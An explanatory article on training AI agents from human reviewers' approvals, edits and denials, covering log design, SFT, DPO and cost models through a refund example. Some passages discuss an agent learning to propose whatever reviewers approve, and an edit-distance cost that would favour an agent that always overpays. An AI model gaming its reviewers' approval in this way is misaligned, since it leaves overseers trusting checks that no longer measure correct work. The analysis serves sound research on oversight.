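# Using reviewer corrections of agent actions as training data

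## What a review log records and how it can train an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, changing a file or paying out money, and other software carries them out. At many companies, the software holds some actions until a person approves, changes or refuses them. The held action is a proposal, and the person who decides is a reviewer, who may be paid staff or the agent's user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent runs.

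A review log is a company's record of its review decisions. The company needed the reviews anyway, so the log is an obvious source of training data for the agent and seems to add no cost. Whether the agent should be trained on it depends on what the log contains and how the training algorithm uses each entry.

An online shop might use an agent to propose refunds. A customer orders goods worth 500 dollars, and one item, a 50-dollar lamp, arrives broken. The agent proposes a refund of 500 dollars. A reviewer changes the amount to 50 dollars, which the shop pays. Refunds are a realistic case for review because BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, lists large refunds among the high-risk decisions that an agent should pass to a human.

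### From proposal to decision

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual page for a software library for building agents, shows how review works. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool (here, one that issues refunds) and fills in its arguments (the order number and the amount). The library checks the call against the developer's list and, if the list requires review, saves the state of the run and stops. The reviewer then approves, edits or denies the call. An approved call runs as the model wrote it, and an edited call runs with different arguments. The library skips a denied call and returns a message to the model, with the reviewer's reason if there is one.

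LangChain also has a fourth option, "respond", in which the reviewer's text is returned as the tool's result. The manual warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the model receives the text as a successful result. A company that logs these replies as "denied" will mislabel them in its training data.

According to Wang and colleagues, the most common production design has only two buttons, allow and deny, plus a way to make the choice permanent. Logs from such products contain no edits. They also record fewer decisions over time, because a user who clicks "always allow" is not shown the next matching action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer guide that the software checks its standing permission rules first, and a call that a rule already allows never reaches the reviewer.

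When a reviewer changes a refund from $500 to $50, the model's own message still contains the call for $500. By default, LangChain adds a note telling the model that its recorded call is "the one you produced, not the one that executed". Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, as it stood in May 2026, said that a developer could change a call before it ran and that Claude would see the result without being told of the change. Training on that conversation alone would show the model a $500 refund followed by a success message, which is the opposite of what the correction should teach.

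### The fields of a useful log

So the log has to store the proposal and the executed action separately. It also needs several other things, which the lamp refund illustrates.

| Field | Entry for the lamp refund |
|---|---|
| Context | Customer's message, itemised 500-dollar order, refund rules |
| Proposal | Refund 500 dollars; version of the model that wrote the proposal |
| What the reviewer saw | The proposal, the customer's message and the itemised order |
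| Decision | Edit, with the reviewer's identity and the time |
| Edited version | Refund 50 dollars |
| Reason | "Only the lamp was broken" |
| Action carried out | Payment of 50 dollars |
| Later outcome | No complaint after 30 days |
| Why the item was reviewed | Amount above the shop's 200-dollar threshold |

A review log stores the action carried out as well as the edited version because a payment, for example, can fail after the reviewer has signed off. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which software checks the approval record immediately before an irreversible action. The record stores each edit as the original, the change and the result, and the software may execute only the result. The researchers note that a valid record still does not guarantee that the outside system received the action.

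The log records the later outcome in a separate field because reviewers make mistakes. If the customer later shows that the whole order arrived smashed, 500 dollars was right and the reviewer's edit was wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues measure how often an automatic rule disagrees with past reviewers, and they treat the result as a proxy for what a review would have decided, not as a measure of correctness.

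Ordinary logs are more likely to lose the record of what the reviewer saw than any other field. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a line reading "Alice approved", which does not show what her approval covered. They would store a fixed copy of the evidence on her screen and the version of the approval rules then in force.

In an experiment, what the screen showed reviewers strongly affected which agent actions they approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. Neither the recipient nor the file name looks suspicious, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Volunteers approved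 55.0% of the unsafe proposals when they saw a bare prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when the interface organised those same facts around the consequence of the action. Approvals of harmless proposals fell much less, from 91.7% with the bare prompt to 85.8% with the organised screen.

The participants were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory, and the gap between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance. The drop from 55.0% is less likely to be. For training, this means the label on a proposal depends partly on the interface. An approval from someone who saw one line of text is weaker evidence than one from someone with the order history open, and nobody can tell the two apart later if the log records only "approved".

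The last field in the table, the reason for the review, matters because most systems send only some proposals to a person. A flagging filter is the rule or model that decides which proposals a reviewer sees. LangChain lets developers write one as a short function that checks a call's arguments. The call waits for a reviewer if the function returns "true" and runs if it returns "false". A team might also run a random audit, which picks proposals at random at a known rate, whether or not the filter flagged them. Entries from the filter and the audit can look identical in every other field.

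Real datasets rarely contain all of this. Bindschaedler and colleagues converted three public datasets into records of roughly this kind. The 33,056 entries from code review include approvals, rejections and times, but no edits. The 236,532 entries from translation include approvals and edits, but no rejections or times. Only the smallest set, 1,447 entries from a writing assistant, includes approvals, edits and rejections.

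### The training methods

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$ given a context $x$. Training changes these probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method, but it requires someone to write a good target output first. The developer supplies a context and the target, and training raises the probability that the model produces that target.

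Judging is often easier than writing. In a pairwise preference, a person looks at two outputs that the model generated independently for the same context and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

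where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward directly: the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) combined the methods in three steps, starting with SFT, then fitting a reward model to human preferences, then running reinforcement learning against that reward model. The resulting InstructGPT models did well enough that people preferred the outputs of one with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The usual objective in the last step is

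$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Without that penalty, the policy can start producing outputs that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

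Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the best policy for the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Let $s(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy makes an output more likely than the reference does. Solving for the reward then gives $\beta\, s(y)$ plus a term that depends on the context alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards in the same context, so that extra term cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

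$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the policy's implied reward currently ranks the rejected output higher. The model version is worth logging because the formula also uses a reference policy, which Rafailov and colleagues set, when possible, to the model that generated the data.

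### One refund as training data

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can serve as a target, a preference or a cost, so the lamp refund fits all of these methods. Suppose the policy currently gives the 500-dollar proposal a probability of 0.30 and the 50-dollar proposal 0.10.

For SFT, the entry pairs the context with the target "refund 50 dollars". The loss is $-\log 0.10$, or about 2.30, and it falls to 0.92 if training raises the target's probability to 0.40. The calculation doesn't use the figure of 500, so the bad proposal becomes less likely only to the extent that the better one takes probability from it.

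When the entry is used as an edit pair, the 50-dollar version is $y_w$ and the 500-dollar version is $y_l$. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of the 50-dollar refund from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers that of the 500-dollar refund from 0.30 to 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.55 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Both changes contribute to the fall.

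When the entry is used as a penalty, the 500-dollar proposal gets a bad score, and reinforcement learning makes proposals like it rarer. Somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be. Misra and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of word fragments that turn one text into the other. If edits were counted in characters instead, changing 500 to 50 would take one deletion and get the same penalty as removing a stray comma from the apology to the customer. A shop would probably prefer a penalty based on the 450-dollar difference.

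The other decisions give the algorithm less information. If the reviewer had denied the refund outright, there would be no 50-dollar version, so the entry could supply a penalty but neither a target nor a pair. An approval is what Misra and colleagues call an "empty edit". The proposal can serve as its own target, with a penalty of zero, but there is again no pair.

### A month at the shop

Suppose the shop is larger, and its agent proposes 10,000 refunds in one month. Of these, 200 are wrong, meaning that the shop would not make them if it knew all the facts. These figures are invented.

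The shop could have a reviewer see all 10,000 proposals, but that is expensive and may not produce careful review. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to people leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk actions. If the shop follows that advice, a filter sends 500 proposals to reviewers, 120 of which are wrong, and the other 9,500 go through without review.

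Either way, the shop ends the month with a log it plans to train on and three questions to answer. The first is what each decision means, since a reviewer may approve out of haste, deny without saying why, or fix one mistake and miss another. The second is which proposals get a decision at all. The third is whether an agent trained on these decisions learns to issue the right refund or to propose whatever a reviewer will approve.

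## Training on edits

An edit gives a learning algorithm more information than either of the other two decisions a reviewer can make, because it includes a replacement for the proposed action. The replacement may not be the best possible action. A reviewer who cuts the lamp refund from 500 dollars to 50 may leave a clumsy apology in the message to the customer, or forget to add the 8 dollars the shop owes for return postage. If the algorithm treats every edited version as perfect, the agent learns to repeat the apology and leave out the postage.

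### Learning from partial corrections

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) provides a theory for this situation, with search engines, film recommendations and machine translation in mind. For example, a reader might correct a few phrases of a translated page and leave the rest alone. At each step of coactive learning, the system receives a context $x$ and proposes an output $y$. The user returns $\bar y$, which has a higher utility $U$ (its value to the user) than $y$ but may fall short of the best output $y^*$. The system never observes the utilities.

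How much a correction helps depends on how much of the gap it closes. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback $\alpha$-informative if

$$U(x,\bar y) - U(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x,y^*) - U(x,y)\big).$$

Suppose the $500 proposal is worth 0 to the shop, the best response is worth 100, and the reviewer's version, which lacks the postage, is worth 90. That edit closes 90% of the gap. An edit that fixed only the apology might close 5%.

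Their basic algorithm describes each output by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, gives every feature a weight, and proposes the output with the highest weighted total. After a correction it updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t).$$

Features that the user added gain weight and features that the user removed lose it. After $T$ rounds, the average gap in utility between the best output and the proposed one is at most

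$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $w_*$ holds the weights of the user's true utility, $R$ limits the size of the feature lists, and $\xi_t$ is how far correction $t$ falls short of the $\alpha$ standard. If no correction falls short, the first term vanishes, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the bound, so small corrections slow learning but don't stop it. Edits that make things worse are a bigger problem, because the first term never shrinks if they keep coming at the same rate.

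Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether real corrections are improvements, using search records from 16 students. They built a corrected ranking from each student's clicks and compared it with relevance judgements by five other people. The corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining queries were ties because the clicks changed nothing.

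That theory assumes a utility made of weighted features, which describes a language model poorly. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other kinds of model and used DPO for the updates. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and a 13-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant. A second language model served as the expert and edited each output by rewriting only the last 5 to 20 tokens (word fragments). Both models improved by the expert's own measure of reward. They still improved when the researchers let some of the feedback favour the worse output, at rates that rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant.

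These results come from online learning, in which the model keeps changing and each new edit corrects its current output. If training on the expert's edits causes a new mistake, later edits can fix it. A team that trains once on last month's review log has no later edits to fix such mistakes.

### Three objectives for a fixed log

Misra and colleagues start from a fixed log. They write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, although Tucker and colleagues had proved a bound for such learning. They add a comparison of the three uses of an edit, with a separate guarantee for each.

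All three guarantees measure success by the expected edit distance $c(x,y)$, which is how much a user would change output $y$ on average. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, so "best" means needing few edits while staying close to the reference policy. This matches issuing the correct refund only if correct refunds are also the ones reviewers change least.

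Write $y_i$ for the original proposal in record $i$, $y'_i$ for the edited version and $n$ for the number of records. SFT treats each edited version as a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

With enough records, the trained policy reproduces the distribution of edited outputs, so its quality depends on how quickly edits approach the best response. Misra and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the lowest probability, across all proposals, that a user edits a proposal into the best response. They prove that one round of editing reduces a policy's distance from the best policy to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous value, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outputs.

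If the agent starts at a distance of 0.40 from the best policy and $\gamma$ is 0.75, the edited outputs are at most 0.10 away. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, they may be 0.30 away. A larger log of the same kind does not remove this remaining distance, but a second round of training can reduce it. The shop deploys the trained agent, collects edits to its new proposals and trains again, which lowers the 0.10 limit to 0.025, apart from errors due to limited data. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this with growing batches shrinks the average shortfall towards zero.

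DPO uses the loss introduced earlier, with the edited version $y'_i$ as the preferred output and the original $y_i$ as the rejected one. The loss falls as training increases $s(y'_i) - s(y_i)$, the gain in log-probability of the edited version relative to the original.

Partial edits leave no permanent error here, provided that the edits lead from worse to better outputs in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model implies. But the number of records that DPO needs depends on how well the log covers the alternatives. Misra and colleagues express this as a coefficient that compares the policy's error in ranking the kind of pairs it would produce after training with its error in ranking the pairs in the log. If the logged agent proposed only cash refunds, training might still make offers of store credit more likely, and the log would have no pairs to show whether this is a mistake. The coefficient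 would then be large, and so would the number of records needed for the guarantee.

The third method has two steps. The developer first fits a cost model $\hat f$, which predicts the edit distance $c_i$ from the context and the proposal. Out of a set of candidate functions, $\hat f$ is the one with the smallest average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_i - f(x_i,y_i)\big)^2.$$

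Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with low predicted cost:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\bar f(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The function $\bar f$ is a cautious version of $\hat f$. For each output, it returns the highest cost predicted by any function that fits the log about as well as $\hat f$. Without this caution, the agent could drift towards unfamiliar outputs whose cost $\hat f$ underestimates.

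This method needs far fewer records when the cost function is simple, such as one that depends on two or three features, than when it depends on subtle wording. The outputs the best policy would choose must also appear often enough in the log. The bound includes the average of $\big(\pi_*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^2$ over the reference policy's outputs, where $\pi_*$ is the best policy. If the best policy almost always chooses one refund, and the logged agent proposed that refund 10% of the time, this average is about 10. If the logged agent proposed it only 1% of the time, the average is about 100, and that part of the data requirement is ten times larger.

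These results imply that SFT suits reviewers who usually fix everything, DPO suits logs with good coverage, and a cost model suits simple costs. But a developer cannot calculate $\gamma$ or the coverage coefficients from its log, because they all depend on a best policy that it does not know. To choose a method, it would have to try them on held-out data.

### Proposals that nobody edited

The three methods also differ in what they learn when the reviewer leaves a proposal unchanged. The edited version is then identical to the original, so the two terms in the DPO loss cancel and the record contributes $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69, whatever the policy does. Its gradient is

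$$-\beta\,\sigma\Big(-\beta\big(s(y') - s(y)\big)\Big)\,\Big(\nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\Big),$$

and the last bracket is zero when $y' = y$. The weight update in coactive learning is zero for the same reason. The SFT gradient for the same record is $-\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$, which is generally not zero, so SFT makes the unedited proposal more likely. For the cost model, the record is an example with a cost of zero.

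At the larger shop, reviewers saw 500 proposals in a month, 120 of them wrong. Suppose they edited those 120 and left the other 380 alone. SFT would then have 500 targets, and DPO would have 120 useful pairs. If the developer leaves the other 380 records in the DPO dataset, each adds a constant 0.69 to the total loss, so the average loss can never fall below about 0.53.

The missing signal can also affect the agent's behaviour. If most of the 120 edits reduce a refund, DPO could teach the agent to propose smaller refunds in general, and the 380 cases in which the original amount was right would do nothing to counter this.

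### What happened in simulation

Misra and colleagues tested SFT, DPO and two combinations of them on summarising articles and writing emails. They did not run the cost-model method, because the cautious cost function is impractical to compute. The tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Each article comes from one of four sources, and each source has a hidden description of what the user wants, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The agent sees neither the description nor the source's name, so it has to work out the style from past edits.

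Both the agent and the user were language models. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and the user was Qwen3 32B, which received the hidden description and edited the agent's text to fit it. The researchers simulated thorough users, who applied every preference in the description, and partial users, who applied a random selection each time. For each kind of user, they collected 20,000 summarisation records and 10,000 email records. They then tested every trained agent for 200 rounds with a thorough user and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

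The first combined method adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The second trains several policies and chooses among them during the test. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the agent's output, so lower is better. A value of 0.50 means about 50 word changes per 100 words.

| Method | Summaries, thorough users' log | Summaries, partial users' log | Emails, thorough users' log | Emails, partial users' log |
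|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on thorough edits cut the editing of summaries by almost half, while SFT on partial edits hardly reduced it. DPO did equally well on emails whether it was trained on thorough or partial edits.

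On summaries with thorough users, however, DPO did worse than no training, at 1.08 against 0.95. It also did worse when the researchers tested the same trained agents with a different simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.97 against 0.85. Repetition may be part of the reason. Agents trained with DPO or with the combined loss tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repeated passages before scoring. But the combined loss still gave the best summaries in the table, so repetition does not fully explain the result.

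Another possible cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two outputs relative to each other. In the lamp example, the policy initially gives the 50-dollar refund a probability of 0.10 and the 500-dollar refund 0.30. Suppose training lowers these to 0.05 and 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57, even though the correct refund is now half as likely. The lost probability has gone to outputs that no reviewer has compared. The SFT loss for the same change rises from 2.30 to 3.00, so adding it discourages this failure, which may be why the combination worked so well on summaries.

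DPO can also go wrong when some comparisons appear much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an artificial example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number and cannot represent the correct order. When one pair of responses has 50 comparisons and the other two pairs have 5 each, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three. The average reward is then 0.895, below the 1 expected from picking at random. With 10 comparisons per pair, it rises to 1.17. Edit logs are likely to be similarly uneven, because an agent that repeats a mistake receives the same correction many times. However, a large language model is much more flexible than this toy policy, and nobody has shown that imbalance caused the failure on summaries.

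The simulation is good evidence that the choice of method matters, since the best and worst results on the same log differ by a factor of five. It is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because the simulated users always knew what they wanted and never got tired. Their preferences also concerned style, while an action such as a refund can be wrong for other reasons.

### Choosing among trained policies

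No single method was best in every case, so Misra and colleagues trained one policy with SFT, one with DPO and one with the combined loss, and used a bandit algorithm to pick one for each test round. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose performance is unknown, balancing using the best option so far against trying the others.

The algorithm tries each policy once. After that, in round $t$, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

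$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of a policy so far, $N(\pi)$ is the number of rounds it has had, and $\kappa$ is a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that by round 61 one policy has had 40 rounds with an average cost of 0.30, and another has had 10 rounds with an average of 0.40. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, their values are about 0.14 and 0.08. The algorithm picks the second policy, because 10 rounds are too few to rule out that it is better.

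The bandit never had the lowest cost in the table, and the combined loss beat it in three of the four settings. The bandit's advantage is that it avoids very bad results. Its largest reported shortfall from the best method in any setting was 0.159, against 0.577 for SFT and 0.870 for DPO. The combined loss's largest shortfall was practically the same as the bandit's, at 0.161.

The simulation leaves out the risk that this exploration poses to a shop. A bad policy would propose refunds for real customers until the bandit had enough data to identify it as bad. The shop would need to have a reviewer check every proposal during the trial, or run the trial on old cases.

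### Training only on the words that changed

A typical edit changes a small part of the output, but SFT trains on all of it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an output is a product:

$$\log\pi(y' \mid x) = \sum_{t}\log\pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_1,\dots,y'_{t-1}).$$

If the refund proposal has 100 tokens and the reviewer changed one, 99 of the terms are for tokens the agent wrote. In an edit pair, the terms for tokens before the first change cancel because both outputs share the same text up to that point. The terms for tokens after the change do not cancel completely, because the preceding text contains a different refund amount in each output.

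A developer can instead apply the SFT loss only to the changed tokens. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, compared the two options on the same edited texts. They wanted the model Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. An automatic editor, made of scripts and GPT-5, found the first place where Qwen3-32B broke the instruction and replaced as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. Qwen3-32B then continued from the corrected text, and the editor made another edit if necessary.

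Before training, the model followed 13% of the instructions. Training on the whole edited texts raised this to 40.3%, and training on the replaced tokens in a fixed set of edits raised it to 87%. When the researchers kept collecting new edits from the model during training, the rate reached 97%. Performance on olympiad mathematics problems, which the training did not target, fell from 61% to 57% with the fixed set and to 59% with new edits. The methods that trained on replaced tokens also had a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the fixed-set version still beat training on whole texts without this penalty.

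A company that stores the proposal and the edited version separately can work out which tokens changed and try the same thing. But the editor in this experiment corrected the first error in the text, whereas a shop's reviewer may correct only the final amount of a refund. If the agent wrote "the whole order arrived broken" and proposed 500 dollars, and the reviewer changed only the amount to 50, training on the new amount teaches the agent to write 50 after a sentence that justifies 500. The reviewer would have to correct that sentence too.

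### Turning edits into written preferences

Before these experiments, Gao and colleagues had tried to learn from edits without changing the model. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that each edit reflects a preference that can be put into words, and their algorithm, CIPHER, tries to write that preference down. For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges the preferences it recorded for them into one description, and adds this to the agent's prompt. If the user then makes more than minor changes, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain them and stores the result.

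In 200 rounds with a simulated GPT-4 user, the best versions of CIPHER cut the total edit distance from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. An agent that was given the true preferences had much lower totals of 6,573 and 1,851. Methods that wrote one general description for all documents did worse on summaries than an agent that learned nothing. A refund agent could fail in the same way if it turned the lamp edit into the rule "refund one item only" and applied it to an order that arrived completely smashed.

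In a small check with people, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73.3% of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the best competing method. Three people also edited summaries to match a preference that the researchers gave them. Their average total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the agent that knew the true preferences. Since these people were following instructions, their edits are weak evidence of how users edit when they have preferences of their own.

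A manager can read and correct a written preference, and it does not require training a separate model for every user. Fine-tuning, however, can use thousands of edits whose common pattern is hard to put into words.

### Edit distance as a cost

Misra et al. and Gao et al. both score an agent by edit distance. This is reasonable for a writing assistant, because edit distance roughly measures the effort users spend on changes. But a refund agent can cause losses that have little to do with that effort.

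Edit distance can rate an agent that always gets the amount wrong as 60 times better than one that always gets it right. For example, two agents might each write 100-word proposals, consisting mostly of a message to the customer. The first gets every amount right but writes so stiffly that the reviewer replaces 60 words each time, giving an edit distance of 0.60. The second writes messages that need no changes but always proposes 450 dollars too much, so the reviewer replaces one word, the amount, giving an edit distance of 0.01.

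Training on this cost would reinforce the wrong behaviour. The best policy in Misra and colleagues' theory multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{-c/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this raises the probability of an output like the second agent's by a factor of $e^{5.9}$, or about 365, relative to one like the first agent's. The shop loses nothing as long as a reviewer checks every proposal, but it overpays by 450 dollars on each refund that goes out without review.

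The theory's proofs work for any cost with a fixed upper limit, not just edit distance. The shop could divide the error in the amount by the value of the order and add one tenth of the edit distance for the message. On a 500-dollar order, the overpaying agent would then have a cost of about 0.90, and the stiff writer 0.06. This cost may also be easier to predict, since most of it depends on two amounts.

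Neither SFT nor DPO has edit distance in its loss, but this solves only part of the problem, because DPO initially gives important and trivial edits the same loss. Before training, that loss is 0.69 for every edit pair, whether the reviewer corrected 450 dollars or a comma. *DCRM* (2025) proposes rating preference pairs, based on the hypothesis that a model learns most from a pair whose outputs differ greatly in quality and little in other respects. It measures these other differences by edit distance and by the gap between the probabilities that the reference model gives the two outputs. It uses both measures because texts with very different wording can be equally likely. The lamp edit would rate highly, since one small change accounts for the whole improvement.

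Measuring an error by the difference in dollars does not cover everything either. One wrong digit in an account number sends the full refund to a stranger, even if the amount is right. Refunding 10 dollars too little may cost the shop more than refunding 10 dollars too much if the customer never comes back. Someone who knows the business would have to set a cost for errors in each field of the proposal.

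## How edits compare with pairwise preferences

A business that does not want to assign a penalty to every kind of error could show a reviewer two proposals for the same case and ask which is better. Most preference data for language models comes from such choices between independent outputs. An edit also produces a pair, but the reviewer makes the second output by changing the first. DPO works with both kinds of pair, so a developer can easily combine them in one dataset without noticing that they support different conclusions.

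### What one judgement can convey

An edit can carry far more information than a pairwise comparison, which has two possible answers and so carries at most one bit. If a refund can be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 500, a reviewer who types in the right amount picks one of 501 options, which conveys up to about nine bits. A developer would need at least nine well-chosen comparisons to identify the same amount.

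Independently generated pairs rarely offer a useful comparison. With the earlier probabilities of 0.30 for the 500-dollar refund and 0.10 for the 50-dollar one, two independent proposals for the lamp order include one of each in only 6% of cases (2 × 0.30 × 0.10), and 81% of pairs do not contain the 50-dollar refund. A reviewer would have to judge about 17 pairs on average to reach one that compares the two refunds, whereas the lamp edit provides that comparison immediately.

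*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a simulated grid with patches of lava. Randomly sampled pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons taught the learner little about the main danger.

One advantage of comparisons is that they can show a reviewer an option they would not have thought of. If one proposal refunds 50 dollars in cash and the other sends a replacement lamp, the reviewer may well prefer the replacement. A reviewer who sees only the 500-dollar refund will probably just correct the amount.

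### Choices from different sets of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of judgement with one formula. They treat feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, made by a person who tends to choose options with a higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\rho\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\rho\, r(c')}}.$$

The number $\rho$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\rho$ is zero, and mistakes become rarer as $\rho$ grows. With two options and $\rho$ equal to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

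For a comparison, the developer knows $C$, the set of options the reviewer chose from, because both options were on the screen. For an edit, the developer has to guess. The reviewer may have chosen only between the original and the edited version, in which case the lamp edit shows only that 50 dollars is better than 500. Or the reviewer may have chosen among all the responses they could have written, in which case 50 dollars is probably better than every other amount. The second reading lets the developer infer much more from the same edit, but it is wrong here, because the edit leaves out the 8 dollars for postage. Using the edit as a DPO pair follows the first reading. SFT is closer to the second, since raising the target's probability can lower the probability of any other output.

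Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about which options a person had can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. In a review log, the options depend partly on the software. If the screen lets reviewers change the amount but not the form of payment, an edit to 50 dollars in cash is no evidence that the reviewer preferred cash to store credit. Research on robots is also adding options. People usually correct a robot by pushing it, but *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets them move objects in the scene. Similarly, a reviewer at the shop could fix a wrong entry in the order record so that the agent can recalculate the refund. A log should therefore store which changes the reviewer was able to make.

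Larian and colleagues used the same framework to prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited corrections do. The proof depends on comparisons being able to rank any two courses of action, even from different starting points, whereas a correction and its original share a starting point. Preference data for language models normally pairs two outputs for the same context, so it lacks this advantage. With only five judgements, the researchers found that full demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed down the reward most, because each one rules out many alternatives, while a comparison or a correction adds one constraint.

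### When an edit pair obeys Bradley-Terry

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which for independent pairs is an assumption about how people choose. Using DPO on edit pairs requires the model to follow from how people edit.

Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a reviewer who sees proposal $y$ changes it to $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}.$$

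If the best policy $\pi_*$ makes $y'$ three times as likely as $y$, reviewers must change $y$ to $y'$ at three times the rate at which they change $y'$ to $y$.

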